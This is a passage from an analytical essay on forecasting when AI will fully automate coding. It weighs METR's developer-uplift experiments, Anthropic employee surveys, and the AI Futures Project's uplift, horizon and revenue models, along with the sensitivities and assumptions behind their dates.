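METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. In addition, participants who ran several agents at once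 struggled to say how long each task had taken.

These problems get worse as AI agents become more useful, because fewer programmers will agree to work without them. The experiments therefore lose accuracy just as forecasters need them most. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning the tasks itself. It could also randomly choose which developers use AI for everything, but that might make the keenest AI users even harder to recruit.

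Researchers have no such trouble finding participants for surveys, which give much higher numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 from Claude Mythos Preview. Their jobs, tools and projects differ from those of METR's volunteers, and METR's experiment began eight months earlier, either of which could explain part of the gap. But METR found in its first study that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

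Forecasters have made similar mistakes. When the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published its finding of a slowdown. One of the authors later said on the project's blog that they had overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, and that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

### From an uplift of 2 to an uplift of 20

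Lifland and colleagues nevertheless prefer to base the threshold for the Automated Coder on coding uplift. In a simple calculation from August 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months and found that uplift would rise from 2 to 20 by May 2028.

According to the AI Futures Project, he treated METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. He weighed it against the Anthropic survey and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive overall. Coding alone should have benefited more than research labour as a whole. The table keeps his other inputs and changes only the present uplift.

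| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The dates span more than two and a half years, slightly more than the horizon forecast shifts when the requirement rises from 1 to 125 work-years. The low uplift estimate probably gives too late a date, because METR's figures describe older tools. If uplift was 1.04 to 1.2 in November 2025 and the gain above 1 doubled every 5 months, uplift had reached about 1.14 to 1.7 by August 2026.

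The forecast date is less sensitive to the uplift needed for an Automated Coder. The full AI Futures Model implies 32 instead of 20, and using 32 delays the date by only three and a half months. Whether doublings get easier or harder also matters less, because so few remain. With 4.2 doublings left, changing *d* from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the date by about 7 months, compared with 38 months for the ten horizon doublings in the earlier example. This smaller effect depends on present uplift being around 2. If it is 1.04, nearly nine doublings remain and the same change in *d* moves the date by three years.

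Using uplift therefore reduces uncertainty about the forecast's endpoint but increases uncertainty about its starting point. This is probably an improvement, because experiments can refine an estimate of present uplift but can't reveal what horizon a future Automated Coder will have. For now, though, METR has measured horizons much better than anyone has measured uplift.

The growth rate is also less certain than it looks. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 seven months later, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five. The two survey figures also aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code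 and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey.

The project argues that employees' exaggeration shouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it has been getting worse. This is right if they always overstate the gain (uplift minus 1) by the same factor, such as two. Other errors can change the doubling time substantially. If employees were right about 1.25 but the later uplift was really 2, the gain doubled twice in seven months instead of 3.6 times. If they always reported 1.2 times their true uplift, the gain grew from 0.04 to 2.3 and doubled almost six times. When uplift is close to 1, even a small error in it causes a large percentage error in the gain, which is the quantity forecasters extrapolate.

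A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that uplift describes how much AI helps programmers, whereas an Automated Coder has to work without them. Multiplying even a large uplift by zero programmers gives zero. The reader thought evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of AI speeding people up.

In Kwa's equations, an uplift of 20 corresponds to AI doing 95% of the work. If the company then fired everyone, the other 5% would never get done. The AI Futures Model avoids this result only because it lets the automated share exceed 100%. Treating an uplift of 20 as full automation therefore requires judging that AI will be able to do every essential task, much like judging that some finite horizon is long enough.

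### What to make of three similar dates

The horizon, uplift and revenue versions of the AI Futures Model gave nearly the same date when run with Kokotajlo's inputs. The more independently he chose the inputs for each version, the more this agreement supports his threshold.

The uplift version still needs a guess about how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, for example whether AI will still be unable to do a few of them long after it can do most. Kokotajlo and his colleagues set the present uplift and its growth rate, and the model combines these with the guess about difficulty to calculate when AI can do every coding task. In the horizon version, they choose the endpoint directly.

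The revenue version fits the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. But the forecast also relies on judgment. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters used five- to sevenfold because they expected a slowdown. They then had to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

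Each version therefore lets its user reach a range of dates, and the date they expect may influence which horizon, uplift or revenue seems reasonable to them. A better test would be to have different people choose the inputs for each version without seeing one another's dates.

Kokotajlo also mentioned a fourth calculation that gave a similar date. AI 2027 was published in spring 2025, and in its scenario automated coding arrives about 21 months later. The AI Futures Project compared the scenario with what had happened since and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75% of that pace, the 21 months become 28 and automated coding arrives in mid-2027, while at 60% they become 35 and it arrives in early 2028.

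This calculation reproduces its authors' assumption more directly than Cotra's model did. The grading measures how fast events are moving along the scenario, but the authors chose the 21 months. If they had written a scenario with the same early chapters in which automated coding took ten years, the same grades would have given a date in the late 2030s. Events that match the early chapters support the scenario a little, mainly against scenarios that start differently.

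The three methods that agreed in August all used the same model. METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied a larger speed-up from AI than was likely under that model, whoever's inputs were used. If the assessment is right, the model was missing something important even though the methods agreed.

When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast, their method based on self-reported uplift put the Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, while most of their other methods gave 2027. They think uplift may grow faster than the steady exponential they assumed, and that the self-reports may be too optimistic. These errors would partly cancel, but nobody knows how large they are.

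For milestones beyond AI research, measured trends help even less. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report on Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task as one more research milestone. People who expect later dates often dispute that step because they think AI will need data from fields where data is slow to collect. Faster progress at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds, and a longer time horizon on software tasks wouldn't either.
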